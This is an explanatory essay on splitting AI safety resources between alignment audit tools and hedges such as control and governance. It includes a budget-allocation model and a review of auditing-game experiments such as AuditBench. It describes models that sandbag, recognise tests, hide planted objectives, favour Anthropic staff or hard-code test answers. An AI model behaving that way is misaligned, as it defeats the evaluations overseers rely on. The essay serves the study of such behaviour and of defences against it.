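# How to divide AI safety research between audit tools and hedges

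## The choice between audit tools and hedges

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these models on huge quantities of data instead of programming them by hand, so they do not know in detail how a model works and cannot check what it will do by reading its code. Some researchers respond by building audit tools to examine a model's internal workings for hidden flaws. Others build hedges, which are protections that should reduce the risk even if audit tools never work reliably. Hedges include watching and restricting models while they run, writing rules for the companies that make them, and declining to build or release certain capabilities.

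A laboratory or research funder has limited researchers, computing power and money, and must divide them between audit tools and hedges before anyone knows whether auditing will work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind. Developers have to prepare protections before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those protections necessary. Some approaches might offer robust, general guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but available sooner. The team thinks it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it favours protections that developers could put in place quickly. This preference depends heavily on the expected date, and someone who expected to have thirty more years would have good reason to put more resources into the slow, general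 methods.

### What an alignment audit looks for

Audits exist because of misalignment, which Shah and colleagues define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. One example is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. They use "knowingly" loosely to include biases learned in training, so the definition does not require malice or human-like plotting. It does exclude honest mistakes, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Ordinary testing works well for such mistakes because the system isn't working against the tester, as a misaligned system might be.

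Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the deceptive capabilities for which experimental evidence is growing. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. It can also underperform on purpose to look less dangerous than it is, which is called sandbagging. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes sandbagging among the problems with current safety evaluations. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Running more tests of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

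An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour or goals. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for the harder part of this work, finding out whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing unintended objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include unwanted habits such as flattering users. Under either definition, an audit examines what a model is inclined to do, including when it has no reason to think anyone is checking, whereas a capability test measures what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack.

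### Black-box and white-box methods

A person buying a used car can test-drive it and listen for odd noises. That is a black-box method, since it uses only what goes in and what comes out. A mechanic who opens the bonnet and measures the pressure in each cylinder is using a white-box method.

Black-box auditors of a language model send it text and study its replies, including any chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also use prefilling, a technique described by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and has the model continue from there. This can draw out material the model would otherwise withhold. White-box auditors read or change the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular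 text). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which means access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings.

Most white-box auditing draws on interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. This is hard because a single artificial neuron rarely represents a single idea. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and an idea is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to one recognisable concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example with three neurons. A researcher has the model process text about cats in many contexts, averages each neuron's activity, and gets, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These three numbers define a direction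 in space that, with luck, represents the concept of cats.

A probe is a simple detector trained on a model's activations to output whether a given concept seems to be present. Probes take little compute, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what its makers thought to look for. It also detects correlation, so a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the concept in deciding what to do.

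A sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly removes the need to know in advance what to look for. It is a small, separate network that represents a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those few features. Researchers then inspect what each feature responds to and label it. They don't yet know how faithfully the features describe the model, or whether they match the concepts an auditor cares about.

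Steering changes a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen direction to its activations, such as one associated with honesty, and checks whether the answers change. This also helps test whether the direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot do.

### What the hedges are for

Control is the practice of monitoring, restricting and containing a model on the assumption that it may be misaligned. Shah and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for somebody else. The operator limits which files, tools and accounts the model can reach. People or other AI systems review its actions, and the operator blocks suspicious ones or shuts the model down. If auditing misses a flaw, control is supposed to keep it from causing a disaster. The monitor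 has to recognise harmful actions but doesn't have to work out why the model took them.

Governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that shape what developers do, such as mandatory incident reporting, outside evaluation and agreed thresholds of unacceptable risk. If auditing fails, governance is meant to keep careful developers from losing out to competitors and to ensure that someone outside the company learns of problems and can act on them. But governance is only partly a hedge, because some rules, unlike a requirement to report dangerous incidents within days, depend on auditing. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a growing number of governance instruments call for evidence of properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that current methods cannot verify.

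A capability limit is a decision not to train, release or grant access to a capability, or to delay doing so. If a system cannot design a pathogen, it cannot do so in pursuit of a hidden goal. The neatest way to impose a limit would be to delete the capability from a finished model, but Shah and colleagues called this technically elusive in 2025. That leaves decisions about training, release and access, which protect against different threats. Restricting a model to vetted customers guards against criminals who want to use it, but does little about a misaligned model already running inside the company that built it.

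A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers who write safety cases commonly sort their arguments into a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also adopts. An inability argument is that the system isn't capable of doing the harm, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that the system wouldn't try. Capability limits support inability arguments, control measures support control arguments, and audit tools mainly support alignment arguments. Governance determines who has to make the argument and who can reject it.

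Audit tools and hedges overlap, though. Developers usually establish inability by testing, and a model can undermine those tests by sandbagging. A hedge that relies on such tests, or on auditing, protects less than it appears to. Control monitors can use probes as alarms while a model runs, so the same research can serve both audits and hedges.

### Three levels of maturity

Whether auditing "works" depends on what an auditor must be able to claim, and stronger claims are much harder to support.

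At the lowest level, auditors find some flaws. This is easy to confirm, because an auditor who suspects that a model favours one brand of bottled water can test for it, and the developer can then try to fix the problem. But the auditor cannot tell how many flaws remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

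At the next level, auditors find most flaws and know their error rate. Measuring that rate requires a count of all the flaws in a model, which nobody has for real models. Researchers instead train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and give it to auditors who have not been told what it is. These models, called model organisms, let researchers measure how often auditors miss a flaw and how often they raise a false alarm. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human experts are scarce and cannot repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. Anthropic therefore also uses investigator agents, which are AI agents that carry out the audit and can start afresh as often as researchers like.

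An error rate measured on planted flaws applies to real flaws only to the extent that the two are similar, and Anthropic warns that they may not be. The rate is also specific to the kind of flaw tested. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, so its detection rate gives little information about models that hide their sabotage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named roughly this middle level as a target for 2027.

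At the highest level, an auditor can justify the claim that a model has no dangerous flaw. An example with invented numbers illustrates how far away that is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous flaw, and that an audit catches 90% of the flawed models and never flags a sound one. The audit then passes 10 flawed models and 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.1%. This is much lower than the 10% chance before the audit, but still far too high if the flaw could cause a catastrophe.

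Bringing the figure down to one in 10,000 would require an audit that misses at most about nine of every 10,000 flawed models. Auditors who catch all *n* planted flaws can claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below roughly 3/*n*. To demonstrate the required rate, they would have to catch about 3,300 planted flaws without a miss, and those flaws would have to be independent of one another and representative of real ones.

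Even this is too favorable to audits, because it treats flaws as random draws from a known distribution. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment a problem of evidence of absence and argues that no finite set of tests can give full assurance, since the range of possible inputs is effectively unbounded. He draws a comparison with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he does not propose that number for AI. Alignment researchers lack the base rates and well-defined failure modes that aircraft engineers have, and an AI system, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

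The strongest reason to want white-box tools in particular is that two models with identical test records can still differ inside. If researchers could break a network into all its components and describe each one, they might be able to state that none of them produces deliberate bad behaviour. This goal is called enumerative safety. Sharkey and colleagues think achieving it in full needs substantial progress both in taking networks apart and in describing the parts. They consider narrower claims more feasible, such as that a model contains no mechanism relating to bioweapons.

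To mature in time, audit tools would have to become reliable enough to inform release decisions before AI systems can cause catastrophe. The middle level could be enough if hedges covered the flaws an audit was known to miss. Only the highest level would let a developer rely on an audit alone.

### Who makes the choice

Laboratories have the most options. They hold the weights of their own models, so they can pursue white-box auditing on the newest systems, and they can build control measures into their products or hold back a release. Caution also loses them sales and lets competitors gain on them. Laboratories have not all made the same choice. Seth and Sankarapu describe Google DeepMind turning away from the most ambitious interpretability work, with Anthropic as the counterexample.

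A philanthropic funder can pay for any kind of research but cannot delay a model or look inside one a company keeps private. Its grantees can do white-box work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The Singapore Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. That lag may be tolerable, but methods that work on an open model also have to work on a closed one. The funder can also pay for governance research, which needs no access to weights.

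Governments can fund research too, and only they can compel companies to act. A state can require companies to admit outside auditors. It can also impose a capability limit on every developer within its borders at once, which removes some of the competitive disadvantage a laboratory would face if it stopped alone. These measures have limited reach because models and their effects cross borders.

These organizations can do different things, so the best division for the whole field may not be the best for any one of them. A foundation that thinks half of all safety money should go to audit tools might still spend nothing on them if the laboratories already fund that work and nobody funds the hedges.

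## A simple model of how to split a research budget

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the best split depends on what the funder believes. It is simple enough to work by hand.

Call the share of the budget for audit tools *x*, which leaves 1 − *x* for hedges. Auditing matures in time with probability *p*. If it does, audits remove a fraction *A*√*x* of the risk of catastrophe, where *A* is the fraction they would remove with the whole budget behind them. If it doesn't, they remove nothing. Hedges remove *H*√(1 − *x*) in both cases. The expected reduction in risk is

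pA√x + H√(1 − x)

The square roots stand for diminishing returns. A funder has to quadruple spending to double the effect, because the best projects get money first and later grants go to weaker ones.

At the best split, moving another dollar in either direction gains nothing. A little extra money adds risk reduction at the rate *pA*/(2√*x*) if it goes to audit tools and *H*/(2√(1 − *x*)) if it goes to hedges. Setting these rates equal gives √*x*/√(1 − *x*) = *pA*/*H*. Squaring both sides and solving for *x* gives the best share:

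x* = (pA)² / ((pA)² + H²)

Suppose that spending the whole budget on auditing would remove 60% of the risk if auditing matures (*A* = 0.6), and spending it all on hedges would remove 30% (*H* = 0.3). If *p* is 0.2, the best share for audit tools is 0.12²/(0.12² + 0.3²), or about 14%. That share rises to 50% if *p* is 0.5 and to 72% if *p* is 0.8.

The split depends only on the ratio of *pA* to *H*. Someone who decides that hedges are half as good as they had thought should change the split exactly as if they had doubled *p*. So whether control works matters as much to the budget as whether interpretability will work.

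Moderate mistakes about *p* only slightly reduce the amount of risk removed. If *p* is really 0.2, the best split removes 32.3% of the risk on average, and an even split removes 29.7%. A larger mistake, such as acting as though *p* were 0.8, lowers the figure to 26.1%, which is less than the 30% available from hedges alone.

### Diminishing returns

The formula gives both audit tools and hedges some of the budget unless one of them is worthless. When *p* is 0.2, moving the first 1% of the budget from hedges to audit tools adds 1.2 percentage points of expected risk reduction from auditing and loses about 0.15 from hedging. So even someone who expects auditing to fail should fund a little of it.

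But this depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses a logarithm instead. He argues that when people don't know a problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent, and the best share for audit tools becomes *pA*/(*pA* + *H*). The table compares both curves to constant returns, where the last dollar does as much good as the first.

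| Chance that auditing matures in time | Constant returns | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| 50% | any split | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 72% | 62% |

With constant returns the funder should put everything on the better bet. The faster returns diminish, the closer the split comes to even.

Fixed costs can also make the best share zero. Suppose the first 20% of the budget spent on audit tools yields nothing, perhaps because it goes to computing power and a team large enough to study a frontier model, and further spending follows the square-root curve. With the same *A* and *H*, the funder should spend nothing on audit tools if *p* is below 25%. Just above 25%, the best share for audit tools jumps to 36%. A small grant for audit tools would be wasted unless somebody else had already paid the fixed cost.

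### Protections that fail together

Suppose a developer audits a model before release and monitors it afterwards, and each check misses 30% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, 9% of dangerous cases get past both checks. If the monitor misses 60% of the cases that the audit missed, 18% get past both. If the two checks miss exactly the same cases, 30% get past both, so the monitor adds nothing.

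The monitor's own miss rate is 30% throughout, so the developer can't use separate test records to work out how well the two protections perform together. The developer has to test both on the same cases.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to techniques that fail in unusual circumstances, even if those techniques fail more often. In the example above, adding an independent monitor that misses 40% of cases leaves 12% uncaught, compared with 18% for the correlated monitor, which is better on its own.

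Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques by asking which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, including learning from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. A method that reads and edits a model's internal representations avoided most of these weaknesses, but it remained vulnerable to a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. This somewhat supports including interpretability in a portfolio. As Dung and Mai acknowledge, the comparison rests on reasoning rather than experiments. It also leaves out control and governance, so it gives no figure for the overlap between audits and hedges.

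Some overlap seems likely, because language models now do much of the work on both sides, as investigator agents and as monitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. (This 60% is not the 60% in the calculation above, which is the chance that one protection misses a case that the other has missed.)

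Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote didn't always select it. Exam questions are very different from sabotage, and neither paper tested auditors or monitors. Still, a laboratory that builds both from the same model family shouldn't assume they fail independently.

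Overlap between audits and hedges also changes the budget. The model adds their risk reductions, which assumes they never stop the same catastrophe. With an even split and mature auditing, audits remove 42% of the risk and hedges remove 21%, for a total of 64%. If the two were independent, they would remove 55%. If hedges stopped only catastrophes that audits would have stopped anyway, the total would be 42%.

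In this last case, hedges help only when auditing fails to mature, and the funder nearly has to choose between hedges and audit tools. The best share for audit tools is zero if *p* is below 0.4, jumps to 64% just above that, and reaches 80% at *p* = 0.5. Splitting the budget makes sense mainly when the protections cover different things.

### When spending changes the odds

So far the model has treated *p* as fixed, but a large funder would surely change it. Suppose the chance that audit tools mature in time also grows with the square root of spending, from zero with no money to 50% with the whole budget. The best share for audit tools is then 75%, compared with 50% when *p* was fixed at 0.5. If the whole budget would raise the chance to only 20%, the best share is zero, because a little money then buys only a small chance of a small benefit. An estimate of *p* is therefore hard to use without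 an assumption about spending.

How the money is spent matters too. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, who had worked on Air Force research at RAND, argued for running several approaches to the same problem at once. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells his example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

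With one prototype, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two at once, it costs $88 million and takes 50.8 months, because the Air Force can often use the second prototype instead of finishing a bad design. Adding more prototypes saves more time but raises the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, which is to build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last one disappoints. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It is cheaper than building prototypes in parallel but slower, so the choice depends on how much a delay matters.

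In AI safety, tools that arrive late could be useless. If Nelson's Air Force had a deadline of 40 months, one prototype would have a 40% chance of producing a finished aircraft in time. Building two in parallel would raise the chance to 64%, and three to 78%. Building them in sequence would keep it at 40%, because the tests on a second prototype would end only at the deadline.

Scherer finds that the less likely any single approach is to work, the more approaches a sponsor should back, as long as the prize is large enough to justify the effort. This partly reverses the conclusion from the allocation formula, in which a low *p* means less money for audit tools. Someone who thinks sparse autoencoders are unlikely to work might reasonably fund three rival methods as well.

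*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) lists three conditions that favour this strategy: the advance sought is large, nobody knows which option is best, and early prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Audit tools plausibly meet the first two. Whether they meet the third depends on how well a method's success on a small model predicts its success on a large one.

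In the atomic bomb project, the famous case of parallel bets, American officials initially backed five ways of making fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Centrifuges were among the two favourites in December 1941, but officials had cancelled the centrifuge plant by November 1942. But parallel bets are less useful if they share a flaw. Scherer warns of this problem when a single organisation runs all the trials and favours one broad approach. Four interpretability methods that all assume a model stores ideas as directions in its activity are closer to one bet than to four, because they could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

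### Research that takes years

Money can't always speed research up. A line of audit research that takes five years to produce something a developer can use does no good if dangerous AI arrives in four.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and could double the rate of scientific progress. On that estimate, research that takes five years would be ready in time in at most 80% of cases. If it then works half the time, *p* is 0.4 and the best share in the example falls from 50% to 39%. Research with a long lead time also has to start early, so a funder who waits for proof that it will be needed is in effect choosing not to fund it.

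Ord set out the reasons for working early or late in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who works on a threat decades ahead may solve the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done that early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He preferred to begin with work that keeps its value or multiplies, such as choosing a direction, training people and building a movement.

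On the other side, Ord put serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. If each discovery in interpretability depends on the one before, this is the best argument for starting on it early. Ord was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 26 years away. His own median is now 2038, only 12 years away, and researchers can study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason for delay than it was. It still matters because Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he points out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years ago. Audit tools built around the details of transformers could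 be obsolete before anyone badly needs them. Political influence and trained staff would be easier to redirect.

Cotton-Barratt replied to Ord by arguing for more direct work soon. If AI comes early, few people will have had time to prepare, so each extra bit of preparation matters more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their median estimates, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios shows that, by these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about 3.3 times as much.

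Ord's other model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, and it made the later scenario about 50% more valuable than the early one. He called both models "still quite crude". For a budget today, his reasoning favours spending more on hedges that are ready within a year or two than the probability of early AI alone would justify. It doesn't favour dropping slow research, and Ord wants a shared portfolio that guards against early AI while keeping some projects that take years to produce results. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it.

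### People and other funders

It is easier to move money between research topics than to move researchers. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He found that even a small change of topic took a substantial amount, but that the extra cost may be more than offset because targeted grants attract more productive scientists. Funders rarely pay for the change itself, and Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

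AI researchers may switch more easily than biomedical scientists, but even modest switching costs can outweigh the gain from moving to the formula's split. Suppose a laboratory has half its safety staff on audit tools and comes to believe *p* is 0.2. Cutting that share to 14%, the formula's result, raises the expected risk reduction only from 29.7% to 32.3%, and the whole gain disappears if the move costs more than about 15% of the budget. Such a laboratory would do better to leave people where they are and change whom it hires next.

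People should also work where they have a comparative advantage, which isn't always where they are best in absolute terms. For example, suppose one researcher could finish ten audit projects or six control projects a year, and a colleague could finish four audit projects or five control projects. The researcher is better at both, but should do the audits while the colleague does control. Together they would finish ten audit projects and five control projects. If they swapped, they would gain one control project and lose six audits.

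The best split can therefore differ for money and staff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will probably be scarcer than money, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly. It suggests that people who can do useful work immediately should concentrate on early scenarios and that funders should look somewhat further ahead. A control researcher and a foundation could both follow this advice and favor opposite sides of the split, even if they agree on *p*.

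The formula describes the whole field's budget, so a single foundation should fill the gap the others leave. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so that an even split is best, and the laboratories spend $50 million on audit tools and $30 million on hedges. A foundation with $20 million should give all of it to hedges. If a second foundation with $20 million does the same without knowing the first's plan, hedges end up with $70 million and audit tools with $50 million, when each should have had $60 million. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a similar problem among competing firms: uncertainty justifies some duplication, but firms acting separately may produce too much of it. Funders can avoid most of this problem by publishing their plans.

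### Tools that partly work

The assumption that immature audits are worth nothing is too pessimistic, since a developer can fix whatever flaws they find. Suppose audit tools that don't mature in time would still remove 10% of the risk if they received the whole budget. At *p* = 0.2, the average value of auditing rises from 0.12 to 0.2, and the best share of the budget for audit tools rises from 14% to 31%. At *p* = 0.5, that share rises only from 50% to 58%. The case for audit tools therefore depends more on the value of partial success when full success is less likely.

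Partial success can also be harmful if a developer releases a dangerous model because a weak audit found nothing. If immature tools increase the risk by 5% instead of reducing it by 10%, the best share for audit tools at *p* = 0.2 falls to 7%. The best split therefore depends partly on whether developers treat a clean audit as permission to release, which is more a question about institutions than about interpretability.

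### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The inputs to this kind of calculation have to be estimated separately. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues worked at the same institute, but their estimates differed so much that combining the lowest ones gives a ratio of about 0.1 and combining the highest gives about 150. He thought that using a different person's estimates might be enough to reverse the conclusion.

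Models of how fast to spend have the same problem. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AI arrives soon. It recommends faster spending only if the model is correct, and adds that the model is not correct.

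An average also leaves out some things a funder might care about. With *p* at 0.5, an even split removes 64% of the risk if auditing matures and 21% if it doesn't, while spending everything on hedges removes 30% in both cases. The even split is better on average, but a funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome could prefer the hedges. The choice between them depends on the funder's values. "Risk" also covers harms that call for different protections. An audit for hidden goals does little to stop a criminal with a stolen copy of an AI model, so a funder who worries mostly about theft should use a much lower *A*.

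The model also assumes that the funder splits the budget only once. A real funder can pay for an early test of the audit tools and then move money based on the results, so a small initial investment in auditing is worth more than the formula implies.

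## Experiments in which auditors look for planted flaws

The clearest evidence about audit tools comes from experiments on model organisms, in which auditors search for a flaw that other researchers planted. The researchers can give the auditors a different tool and see whether they do better, which is close to what a funder wants to know before paying for more tools like it.

### Games with human auditors

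Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a chatbot to exploit the systematic mistakes of reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. They also trained it to conceal that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams of auditors discovered the planted objective.

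*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams using interpretability to find the objective, by inspecting which SAE features were active. SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game. Marks and colleagues also used two black-box techniques that later researchers adopted. One is to have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and the other is to have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information in its replies may hide less when it writes in another role. Four teams are too few to measure how much each technique contributed.

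Auditors did badly in a harder game at the end of 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the sandbagging models but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also gave false alarms, because the opposing team had planted harmless habits such as overusing double negatives.

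In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved sound models too. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Marks and colleagues gave their auditors only flawed models, whereas Taylor and colleagues' auditors had to decide whether each model was flawed. A developer has to make the same decision before a release, so the sandbagging game is the more realistic test in this respect. But it may be too hard, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, models trained directly to hide their abilities could be harder to catch than models that start doing so by accident. They also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, so they don't claim to have measured a detection rate.

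### AuditBench

To measure one, researchers need far more audits than human teams can supply. AuditBench, the benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, uses an investigator agent in place of human auditors.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model made by Meta, and trained versions of it that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the transcript-trained models on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the document-trained models on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

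Many of these models described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. In the lighter version, they collected prompts that had led the model to confess and trained it on replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. In the heavier version, they also trained it against the original confessions. They combined fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment, which produced 56 models.

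The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

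| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

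The three best tools are black-box. In each, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the replies together. The same tricks did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write every prompt itself. The researchers did not test a batch version of ordinary chat, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the tricks and how much from the number and variety of prompts.

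White-box tools helped with only one of the four types of model.

| How the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, lighter concealment | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts, lighter concealment | Less than one point either way |
| Documents, heavier concealment | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts, heavier concealment | Down 3.8 points |

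These effects almost cancel out when averaged over all the models, in large part because one tool, honesty steering, did so much harm. The other four white-box tools average about three points above ordinary chat.

The type of model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with lighter concealment and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with heavier concealment. On the latter, the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best tool beat chat by only 2.1 points.

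The winning black-box tool, text completion in batches, also had uneven results. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained types, which implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. This makes sense because the document-trained models had learned from thousands of texts describing their own flaw, and they are likely to reproduce some of those texts when continuing plain text. Part of the black-box tools' lead may therefore come from the way the researchers planted the flaws. A flaw that arises by accident is unlikely to come with thousands of such descriptions.

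One behaviour in the benchmark is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a user discusses specific legislation. In the document-trained version with lighter concealment, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE helped in the way a white-box tool is supposed to, by showing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, raised the count to 14, and prefilling and text completion in batches each raised it to 15. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these counts may overstate how well the tools work.

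No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic staff. But when the agent had the model write batches of user messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

AuditBench measures how often auditors miss a flaw but not how often they raise a false alarm. Every model in it has a planted flaw, and the agent gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. It also has only 14 different behaviours, and running the agent more times does not add to them. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, finding all 14 every time would show only that the agent misses fewer than about 21% of flaws like these.

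### Why useful output did not always help the agent

A tool can produce good evidence without making the audit more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent didn't use the tool, or used it badly. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it one prompt at a time. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions of these tools helped by taking this work away from the agent.

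Some tools also distracted the agent. Petri holds automated conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones, but its standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, which few of these models were built to commit. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without Petri. They found the model that defers to users who are wrong more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri), but found the model that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 compared with 60). Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

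The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

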